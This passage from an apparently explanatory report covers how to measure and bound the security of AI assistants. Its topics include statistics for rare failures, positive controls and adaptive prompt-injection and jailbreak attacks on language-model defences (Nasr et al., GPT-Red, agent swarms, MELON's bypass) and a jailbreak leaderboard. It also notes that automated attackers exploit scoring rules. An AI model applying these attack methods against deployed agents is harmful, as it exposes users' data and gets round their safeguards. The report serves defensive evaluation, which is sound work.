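With N = 100,000, r = ½ and τ = ½, this boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur says that for failures rarer than this, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. The boundary does not depend much on the choice of hypotheses, since comparing the higher rate with zero, instead of with half of itself, would only halve the boundary.

Kaur also defends benchmarks against critics who call them worthless, and points out that at a failure rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 attempts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. A system with a 1% rate should fail about five times in 520 attempts, and a system with half that rate about 2.6 times, so a single failure also favours the lower rate, as Kaur's own formula implies. With 520 attempts, a single failure both counts against the system and carries less evidence than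 a clean run only when the rate is between about 1.3 and 2.7 in a thousand.

### Campaigns and positive controls

The calculations so far assume that attempts are independent, as they are with a fixed list of attacks. Attempts are not independent when a skilled tester reads each reply and adjusts the next message. Kaur counts such a campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred messages. A second trial must start again with a different tester or random seed and carry nothing over from the first. Counting each of the hundred messages as a trial would exaggerate the evidence a hundredfold, and Kaur considers this the most likely way for testers to misuse the method in their own favour.

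A single campaign can still be worth a great deal. Let q₁ be the chance that it succeeds against a system with the fault, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed campaign then carries

|log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]| bits.

For illustration, if q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, the failed campaign provides 3.17 bits of evidence, as much as a clean run of about 4,400 prompts at a rate of one in a thousand. If q₀ is 85%, it provides only 0.58 bits, and if q₀ is also 90%, it provides no evidence. A high attack success rate therefore does not make a procedure a good test. For example, a scoring rule that counted harmless replies as leaks would produce a high rate against every assistant, safe or unsafe.

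To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, a system known to have the fault. The owner of the mail assistant could train a copy to obey instructions in incoming mail and give testers both versions without telling them which is which. If the testers cannot break the faulty copy, failing to break the real one means little. Kaur observes that laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report how often their test procedure succeeds against these models.

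A few trials on the control are not enough to estimate q₁ precisely. If nine campaigns out of ten succeed, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 61%. With q₀ at 10%, a failed campaign would then provide about 1.2 bits of evidence instead of 3.17. The copy may also be easier to break than a system with a subtler version of the fault. q₀ is harder to estimate than q₁ because it requires a system that everyone agrees is acceptable. Kaur advises using an upper limit for q₀, which understates the evidence.

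### Attacks that resemble each other

Test collections often contain many variations on a few ideas. Suppose a tester writes 20 templates and fills in each one with 26 different names and subjects, giving 520 emails. If the assistant resists one email from a template, it will probably resist the other 25. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of emails per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. Dividing the number of emails by the design effect gives a rough idea of how many independent emails would be equally informative. With m = 26 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.5. The 520 emails are then worth about 149, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2% instead of 0.57%. If all the emails from a template succeed or fail together, there are only 20 independent trials and the bound is 14%.

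Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly. Either way, the owner needs a value for ρ, and cannot estimate one from a clean run because all its results are the same. The owner could estimate it from the results of an earlier version of the assistant that failed some of the tests, or publish the bound for several values of ρ.

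### One message, many replies

Since language models choose their words partly at random, the owner also has to decide whether the unit being sampled is a message or a reply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent five models the same 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

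Testing with one reply per prompt can also misjudge a model's usual behaviour. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single replies from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority verdict on 20 replies and found that single-reply testing would mislabel about 7.5% of prompts.

Kaur gives Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 as an example of an unclear unit. The card reported that on four of 328 prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers had drawn five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card did not give the number of harmful responses. The four cases support an estimate of the rate per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but readers cannot calculate the rate per response from the published figures.

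### Attacks that nobody drew at random

An upper bound applies only to the set from which the testers drew, unless there is reason to think another set is similar. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages from chatbot users. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real messages. Kaur acknowledges that the real messages came mostly from ordinary use, and that the benchmarks may resemble real attacks much more closely. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks, which Kaur could not find.

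Even a perfect match with past attacks would leave a more serious problem, which is that attackers do not choose emails at random. Suppose the stated set contains 100,000 emails and exactly one of them works, and it works every time. The success rate is one in 100,000, so the second claim is true by a wide margin. A random sample of 2,995 emails would miss the working email 97% of the time. But an attacker who finds that email can send it to every employee and has no reason to send the others.

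### When attack success rates can be compared

An owner may want to show that a new version of the assistant resists attacks better than the old one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for such comparisons. The two attack success rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and the tests must measure those quantities (measurement validity).

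Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, compared with 31% for an established method. They sampled 392 responses per request with their jailbreak and counted any single success as enough, but sampled only one response per request with the established method. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392, so the comparison gives little evidence about which method is better.

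Chouldechova and colleagues tried a method that needs no skill. They sent one of the Llama 2 models 160 unaltered requests from an earlier study, with the randomness set high, and drew 50 responses to each. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In the earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on this model with about 50 attempts per request. The two studies used different judges, so these figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that repetition may explain much of the success of some elaborate attacks.

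The choice of requests can undermine a test's validity. The 160 supposedly harmful requests included one about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities.

The judge, usually another language model, makes mistakes as well. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

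TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Two systems with a true rate of 50% can appear to have rates of 60% and 46%, even if the judge is right 80% of the time on both, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

These errors matter even more for rare failures. If the true rate is one in a thousand and the judge wrongly flags 1% of failed attacks, the measured rate will be about 1.1%, and most of the reported successes will be false alarms. If the judge instead misses half of the real successes, the measured rate will be too low, and a clean run of 520 will support an upper bound of about 1.1% on the true rate, twice the usual figure. A program that searches the replies for planted secrets avoids some of these errors, but it will miss a secret that the assistant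 has translated or encoded.

Detecting an improvement also takes more attempts than bounding a single rate. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,679 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate from 1% to 0.5%. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is about 23%.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A tester who records only success or failure loses information about near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study mostly by researchers at Anthropic, instead estimates the probability that each message produces the unwanted behaviour, even when the reply received was harmless. It then examines how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of messages grows.

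The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, such maxima tend towards one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these, the Gumbel distribution, fits a rescaled version of their probabilities. If Q(n) is the probability that only one message in n exceeds, then under this assumption −log Q(n) falls roughly as a power of n when n is large. Suppose the most dangerous message in 100 typically succeeds with probability 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. A test with 1,000 messages would then almost certainly come out clean. But the exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in messages, and if that trend continues, the most dangerous message in 10,000 will succeed with probability 10⁻², and the most dangerous in 100,000 will succeed one time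 in ten.

Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values in a test set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Their method underestimated the worst query's risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on average behaviour.

The forecast would fail if the messages the system receives in use came from a different source than the test messages. Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts or adaptive attackers, and they checked forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in scale. Ten values are also few for estimating a trend. If encoded emails are dangerous but too rare to appear among the first 1,000, the trend for ordinary emails will not reveal them. A later paper, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), fine-tunes a model so that the same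 method forecasts its risks more accurately. That could make forecasts more useful, although a predictable system can still be dangerous.

These forecasts require the probability of failure for each message, and estimating a small probability by sampling the model directly takes thousands of replies. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number needed. They alter the model's internal states to make an unsafe copy that produces harmful replies more often, then weight each reply by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the copy. If the original is a thousand times less likely than the copy to produce a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. With this method, they estimated probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies.

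Making this estimate requires access to the model's internal states, which an owner who rents a model usually does not have. The estimate will also tend to be too low if the unsafe copy rarely produces the kind of failure that matters. It applies only to one exact wording, and Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast what an attacker gains by repeating attempts. The average success rate is not enough for this. If every harmful request has a 1% chance per attempt, almost all of them will succeed within 1,000 attempts. If 1% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the average is the same, but 1,000 attempts achieve no more than one. Feng and colleagues therefore estimate how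 the chances are spread across requests, using a flexible family of curves called Beta distributions. If S(n) is the share of requests that succeed within n attempts, their forecast for a larger number N is

S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α,

where α comes from the fitted curve and is small when many requests have chances close to zero. With S(100) = 60% and α = 0.4, for example, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%. In their experiments, forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

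The fitted curve describes one combination of requests, attack method, model and judge, and Feng and colleagues warn that it may change if the requests do. Fitting it also requires some successful attacks. After a clean run, the best-fitting curve puts every chance of success at zero, so the forecast is that no number of attempts will ever succeed.

### Residual risk in fuzzing

Software testers have a similar problem with fuzzers, which may run for weeks without causing a crash. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrows a solution from ecology. A biologist who has caught many insects in a forest can estimate the chance that the next one will belong to a new species by counting the species caught exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of that chance is

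f₁/n,

where f₁ is the number of species seen once and n is the number of insects. To see why, imagine setting aside each insect in turn and asking whether its species appears among the others. The answer is no exactly when the species was seen once, so f₁/n is the share of insects that would have been new.

Fuzzing can be compared to sampling insects, with each input as an insect and the path it takes through the program as its species. Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a software library that reads images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was about 0.8 in a million, and no input had caused a crash. Since a first crash would count as a new species, the same figure is an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input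 causes one.

The estimate covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) interprets it as the risk from an attacker whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's. This is useful, but a determined attacker may have a better fuzzer or read the code.

The estimate can also be wrong when the fuzzer learns from its results, as AFL does. Böhme's first tests suggested that the estimates were still reasonably accurate for AFL. Three years later, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) concluded that estimates designed for fuzzers that do not learn are systematically and substantially too low for those that do, because a learning fuzzer becomes more likely to find a particular error as it goes on. A tester who relied on these estimates might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended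 level of risk.

For fuzzers that do not learn, the simple formula usually overestimates the remaining risk, because one input can reach a thousand new parts of a program and the formula counts them all. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) instead count the inputs that reached a part seen only once. The old formula would lead testers to waste about seven times as much time before stopping. Lee and Böhme also tested estimates for learning fuzzers on eight programs, and one existing estimate was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program.

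*Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same formula to reports from people who try out software before its release. If 1,000 reports include 20 faults that were each reported only once, about 2% of future reports should concern unknown faults. This estimate reflects what users do instead of what a fuzzer generates. For security, the relevant population would be attackers, who seldom report the faults they find.

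The estimate errs on the high side only on average, so Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas are too generous in calling it a conservative upper bound. In their simulation of 25 encounters with 20 equally common faults, it was at least as high as the true value only 53% of the time. If every known fault has been reported at least twice, the estimate is zero, which no finite sample could justify.

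Applying the method to the mail assistant would require deciding what counts as a species. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) applied a related estimator to language models, but its species were pieces of knowledge, such as theorems, which are fairly easy to tell apart. If every differently worded reply is a species, almost all replies are new and the estimate stays close to 100%. If the species are broad categories such as "refusal" and "summary", the estimate soon drops towards zero, but a summary that leaks a password would not count as a new species.

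Guarantees that hold for every possible distribution are also weak for rare events. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes one whose margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. For Böhme's 124.8 million inputs after 24 hours, it gives a margin of about 4.5 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, nearly 600 times the estimate itself. The estimate may well be far more accurate, but this guarantee doesn't establish that.

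### What the owner can claim about one in a thousand

Sampling suits the second claim best, because that claim specifies both a set and a rate. To support it, the owner needs a program or list that defines the set of attacks, a random sample from that set, and a scoring rule that testers have checked against human judgment. Each attack should get one reply from a freshly reset assistant, so that earlier messages cannot influence later ones. If the attacks come from templates, the owner should count the templates and adjust the bound.

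After a clean run, the owner could say: "We drew 3,000 attack emails at random from this generator and sent each one once to version 12 of the assistant. None obtained private mail. With 95% confidence, fewer than one in a thousand emails from this generator would succeed." The owner should add how often the same test caught a faulty copy of the assistant. The statement does not cover an attacker who writes better emails than the generator, and it should not appear under a heading such as "99.9% secure".

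If an attack succeeds and the developers repair the assistant, the new version needs to be tested on a fresh sample. If they trained it on the old emails, it will probably resist those even if it still fails on others from the same set.

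## Experiments with attackers who adapt

The third claim about the mail assistant is that an attacker with a stated budget will not get through. Sampling from a fixed set of attacks tests this claim poorly, because a real attacker who sees one email fail can write a better one. The owner needs experiments in which the testers adapt too.

### Why fixed lists of attacks overrate a defence

Publicly listed attacks are usually older than the defence being tested, so its designers may have trained a model on those attacks or reworded the model's instructions until the attacks stopped working. In that case, a low success rate shows that the defence stops attacks its designers already knew about. This is useful, but it is weak evidence that the defence will stop new ones.

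*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences against prompt injection, comparing the most successful fixed attack on each with the most successful attack from programs that revised their text after seeing the results. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% for fixed attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones. The paper also promotes a competing defence, but others report similar gaps. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), success rose by 8 to 40 percentage points across four defences and two models when the attacker could try again.

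Part of this rise comes from repetition alone. On one of the two models in the second study, most of the rise remained even when the attacker never saw the model's responses. But feedback also helps. In *GPT-Red*, an OpenAI study by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), an attacking model succeeded more often when it could see the results of its earlier attempts than when it made the same number of independent attempts. This advantage was larger when the model had many attempts.

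Security engineers also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Auguste Kerckhoffs set out this principle for military ciphers in 1883. An army can quickly change a key that the enemy has captured, but replacing a cipher system that all its units use takes much longer. The mail assistant's owner can't rely on the design staying secret either, because former employees know it and an attacker can often buy the same filter and study it.

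### Broken defences against adversarial examples

Researchers who study adversarial examples learned these lessons first. They have proposed hundreds of ways to protect image classifiers, and other researchers have broken most of the published ones, often with variations on simple, known attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye et al., 2018) and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020) describe such attacks.

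The usual attack on an image classifier uses the network's gradients to choose which changes to make. Many of the original evaluations failed because the defence made these gradients vanish or vary erratically, often unintentionally. The attack then got stuck, although adversarial examples still existed. An attacker who understood the defence could work around this. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) reports that the only general-purpose defence that had held up by then was adversarial training, in which the developer keeps generating new attacks on the network while training it.

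### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers forgot these lessons when they turned to language models. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Three of the defences add wording to the model's instructions, three train the model on known attacks, four use a separate model as a filter, and two depend on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know.

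The attackers all worked in a cycle. They proposed some text, scored the result, kept the most promising attempts and used them to write the next ones. There were four types:

- *Gradient-based attackers* use the model's weights to calculate which changes of token would help. The team found them unreliable for language models and used them on only one defence.
- *Reinforcement-learning attackers* are language models whose weights change as training rewards them for successful attacks. They had 32 sessions of five attempts for each target.
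- *Search-based attackers* use a language model to rewrite the best earlier attempts, up to 800 times per scenario.
- *Human attackers* took part in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The team chose the attackers it thought most likely to beat each defence. It also checked the attacks by hand, because automated attackers sometimes learn to exploit the scoring rule instead of the defence.

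For ten of the 12 defences, attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time on at least one underlying model. The originally reported rates were near zero for most of the 12. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that, in an earlier study, Zhan and colleagues got past all eight prompt-injection defences they tried, with success rates above 50%.

The best-known result concerns two defences that only add text to the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to help the model tell the user's instructions from outside text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Nasr and colleagues tested both on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office tasks while reading material that contains an attacker's text. The benchmark's fixed attack succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, while the search-based attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.

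In the full results, this jump depends on the underlying model. Each table cell gives the success rate of the fixed attack, then that of the search.

| Underlying model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 21%, 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 25%, 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5%, 96% | 1%, 99% | 4%, 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0%, 75% | 0%, 47% | 0%, 69% |

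The 1% comes from MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama that its developers had already trained to resist prompt injection. The fixed attack succeeded on it only 5% of the time without spotlighting, so the low rate is mostly due to the model. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so it could not show whether either defence helped. Spotlighting may have helped that model against the search, which succeeded 75% of the time without it and 47% with it. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness. Their search results vary a lot from run to run, so the drop may be partly due to chance.

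MELON, one of the defences that rely on a secret, was easier to defeat when the attack used knowledge of its design. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless one the second time. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction for that action probably came from the outside text, and MELON raises an alarm. With Llama as the underlying model, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about MELON. With a full description of MELON, the search found text that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

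PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but the search still beat it in 71% of scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Pro. PIGuard also reduced the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 74% to 39%, so an owner comparing defences needs to know both the attack success rate and the task completion rate.

As a group, contestants did better than the automated search. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one contestant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. But this comparison treats hundreds of people as one attacker. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. Claiming that a system resists one skilled attacker is therefore much weaker than claiming that it resists everyone who might enter a contest.

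Nasr and colleagues left out systems in which the agent commits to its plan before it reads any outside text, because most of their attacks would fail against that design.

### Planting a weakness to test the evaluation

When researchers fail to break their own defence, their attack may have been close to working. Circuit Breakers, one of the 12 defences, trains a model to resist jailbreaks. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Schwinn and Geisler made only three changes to an attack from the defence's original evaluation, and the new version succeeded every time. The designers needed a way to find out that their attack was too weak.

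Zimmermann and colleagues offer one for picture classifiers. Their check gives the evaluators a copy of the defended network that certainly has adversarial examples, and sees whether their attack finds any. To build the copy for a given picture, they:

1. keep every layer of the network except the last;
2. make many altered versions of the picture, some with small changes and others with the largest change that the threat model allows;
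3. train a new last layer to give one label to the original and the slightly altered versions, and another label to the heavily altered ones.

If the new layer labels all these pictures correctly, each heavily altered version is an adversarial example. The evaluators then run their original attack on the copy and repeat the process for many pictures. Zimmermann and colleagues expect a sound attack to succeed on at least 95% of the copies. They also try random changes, because a check that random changes can pass is too easy.

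The check flagged 11 of 13 published defences whose original evaluations had all been too optimistic. One of the 11 was a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken. The original attack found an adversarial example in only 4% of the copies. Its code contained a mistake that let parts of the network change during the attack. With the mistake corrected and more steps allowed, the attack passed the check perfectly. On the real defence, it reduced accuracy under attack from the reported 60% to 1% or less.

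Another defence added a detector for adversarial examples, but its evaluation used an attack that did not account for the detector. An improved attack raised the score on the check to 99% and cut the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

The check missed two bad evaluations. In one, the attack worked, but the evaluators had aimed it at the wrong label. In the other, the planted weakness was so easy to find that random changes often worked. The check can also reject a useful attack, as it did with four of the 13 stronger attacks that later broke these defences. Passing the check is necessary for a convincing evaluation but does not prove the evaluation is sound.

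### What a failed attack is worth

The planted weakness is a positive control, so an attack's score on it helps to show how much a failed attack should change the owner's mind. Suppose the owner starts with a 50% probability that a picture has an adversarial example, and that a real one is as easy to find as a planted one. If the attack finds 4% of planted examples, its failure lowers the probability to 49%. If it finds 99% of them, its failure lowers the probability to about 1%. Without this check, the owner cannot tell which case applies.

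Attacks on language models can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, report that safety-trained models sometimes refuse to write the attacks. Access to a model's weights also doesn't guarantee a stronger test. In their experiments, a gradient-based attack with full access to the weights of Qwen3-4B succeeded 24.1% of the time, compared with 45.2% for a search that used only the agent's responses.

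The attacking model matters even more. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind study by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), 16 agents worked together on each attack, sharing notes and seeing one another's best attempts. They tried to make a target model take an unrelated but harmless action in each of 100 scenarios. When the agents ran on three weaker Gemini models, they found no successful attack on Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts per scenario. When they ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, they succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within the full 320.

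An evaluator who used only the weaker attackers could have reported perfect resistance. However, the test left out the defences that Google puts around the model. A model may also be less suspicious of a harmless action than of an obviously damaging one, though an email to an attacker can look harmless too.

A faulty copy of the mail assistant could serve the same purpose if the owner trained it to obey only instructions written in one unusual style and kept the same filters and other protections. Testers who know the design but not the style should be able to discover the style by trying different inputs and studying the replies. The weakness must be hard enough to find that ordinary attack emails don't trigger it, but not as hard as a trigger locked by a digital signature.

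### Whether such determined attackers are realistic

Nasr and colleagues give their attackers plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works. A defender might object that no real spammer has a research laboratory's resources, but Nasr and colleagues argue that needing a few days of computing time does not stop a determined attacker. They contrast this with cryptography, where an attack can require more computation than any existing technology could deliver.

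The results also suggest that many attacks need few attempts. When the search beat an AgentDojo defence, the first success took a median of between 13 and 110 attempts, depending on the defence and the model.

Expert labour is also becoming less of an obstacle. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, and tested it on scenarios from an earlier contest for human attackers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a short account of the project, the model found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, and the human contestants did so in 13%. OpenAI does not release GPT-Red, but the agents in the study by Kurakin and colleagues ran on general-purpose models.

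A better objection is that these experiments give attackers a lot of feedback. Some attackers in the study by Nasr and colleagues could see how likely a filter rated their text to be malicious. A stranger who emails the mail assistant may get no feedback, and the firm may notice if the stranger sends hundreds of odd messages.

However, an attacker can practise on a substitute for the target. Wallace and colleagues let GPT-Red attack a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. The substitute has to resemble the target, though. Hofer and colleagues found that attacks developed on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

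The owner can therefore limit the attacker's budget, but must justify the limit. If the firm uses a commercial assistant that anyone can rent, a limit on emails to the firm does not limit how much an attacker can practise on a rented copy.

### Training on the attacks that testers find

Developers usually respond to a successful attack by training the model on it, but this can offer little protection against attackers who adapt. A fixed attack succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, according to its designers, while the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96% of the time. The search succeeded every time against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, which also train on attacks prepared in advance.

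In a more ambitious approach, the attacking model, GPT-Red, trained at the same time as the models it attacked. Whenever those models learned to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red had to find another. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

Wallace and colleagues tested whether the protection extended to new attacks. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back several whole datasets and all the attacks on coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. Faulty scoring may explain some of the failures, but a substantial share of the new attacks probably still worked.

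GPT-5.6 did better in a fresh exercise in which GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to the model, and fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. This is good evidence of progress because the scenarios were new to both models, although GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for the earlier contest, but those attacks were a fixed set aimed at older models.

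Google's results suggest why testing with a new attacker matters. Kurakin and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from the same human contest succeed against recent Gemini models, but their swarm of agents still succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in a third of scenarios. Training on known attacks seems to protect against similar ones, and a wide variety of training attacks probably helps. Neither company's results show how its model would fare against the other's attacker.

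### Defences that held in 2026

At least two defences survived adaptive tests published in 2026, but neither test was very demanding. Both defences use ordinary code outside the model.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against a set of rules. On AgentDojo, it reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed against Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. The researchers wrote that attack by hand from a single template and used a small, weak model as the agent. A competent attacker would have chosen the standard attack, which worked better, so the owner can learn little from the experiment about what a stronger adaptive attack could do. Narisetty and colleagues call the result one small data point.

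In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a model's instructions and had an attacking program try to extract them in rounds of ten attempts. Five defences that worked by adding instructions or screening inputs had not fully failed after 25 rounds, but all five failed fully within 300. Their scores typically stayed near zero for many rounds and then jumped in a single round, so a short test would have made them look much safer than they were.

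The defence that worked was an output filter that blocks any response containing part of the instructions. The scoring program found no leaks in three runs of 5,000 attacks each, but it looked for the same kind of literal text that the filter blocks. If the model had encoded a secret, the response could have passed the filter and still been scored as safe. The test needed a positive control with encoded secrets. The company behind the study, Swept AI, sells tools for verifying such defences.

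All the defences except the output filter, used together, did better than the study's summary suggests. They let fragments of a secret leak 23 times in 5,000 attacks, but no response contained a complete secret, according to the severity scores.

### What the owner can claim about an attacker with a budget

Experiments can refute the third claim but not prove it. Nasr and colleagues say that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". That result is worth reporting if the testers knew the full design, had strong tools and showed that they could find a planted weakness.

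The owner could then say: "Five teams who knew the design of version 12 each made up to 1,000 attempts to obtain private mail, and none succeeded. Using the same methods, they found the planted weakness in nine of ten faulty copies." Each team counts as one trial, however many emails it sent. The owner should also name the attacking models and describe the feedback the teams received.

The claim should not cover more attempts than the test allowed. Attackers beat Gemini 4 Argon in 13 scenarios after 150 attempts and in 34 after 320, so resistance to 1,000 attempts would be weak evidence of resistance to 10,000. The claim also needs a date, and the owner should repeat the experiment when a stronger attacking model becomes available, even if nobody has changed the assistant.

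## Measurements and incidents in deployed products

In most of these experiments, researchers set up the defence themselves. A firm that rents the model behind its assistant from a large developer instead gets a finished product, with filters and monitoring that the developer runs and can change at any time. Several organisations attack such products from outside and publish the results, so buyers can compare suppliers. Other evidence comes from jailbreak reports and from incidents in ordinary use.

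### FAR.AI's comparison of four products

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured how well four companies' leading products resist jailbreaks. The team, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, tested Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) and Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI). The test set had 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks.

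The team built its attacks from 67 techniques. It adapted most of them from published papers, code collections and online forums, rewriting them because developers tend to block exact copies of well-known attacks. Twenty-three of the techniques carry the harmful request, and the rest disguise it, add to it or follow it up. They can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The team tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester had put together.

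An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. Running all 1,500 attacks on all 360 requests would have required more than two million conversations across the four products, so the team tested them in rounds. It first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. Attacks that worked on at least half of these went on to another 24, and those that again worked on at least half went on to the full 72.

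| Product | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | at least about $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | at least about $14,200 |

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Both methods succeeded most often in the same products and domains, so random search seems to be a good guide to where a product is weak, but it greatly understates the extent of the weakness.

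The counts are probably too low. An automated judge scored the replies, and when people checked 600 of them, they found that it had missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If it missed successes equally often for every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% needed to qualify. In biology the judge missed a third of the successes, so at that rate even an attack that always worked would score only 67%. The miss rate must vary between attacks, since ten did qualify in biology against an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, the absence of universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence of their resistance to such attacks than it appears.

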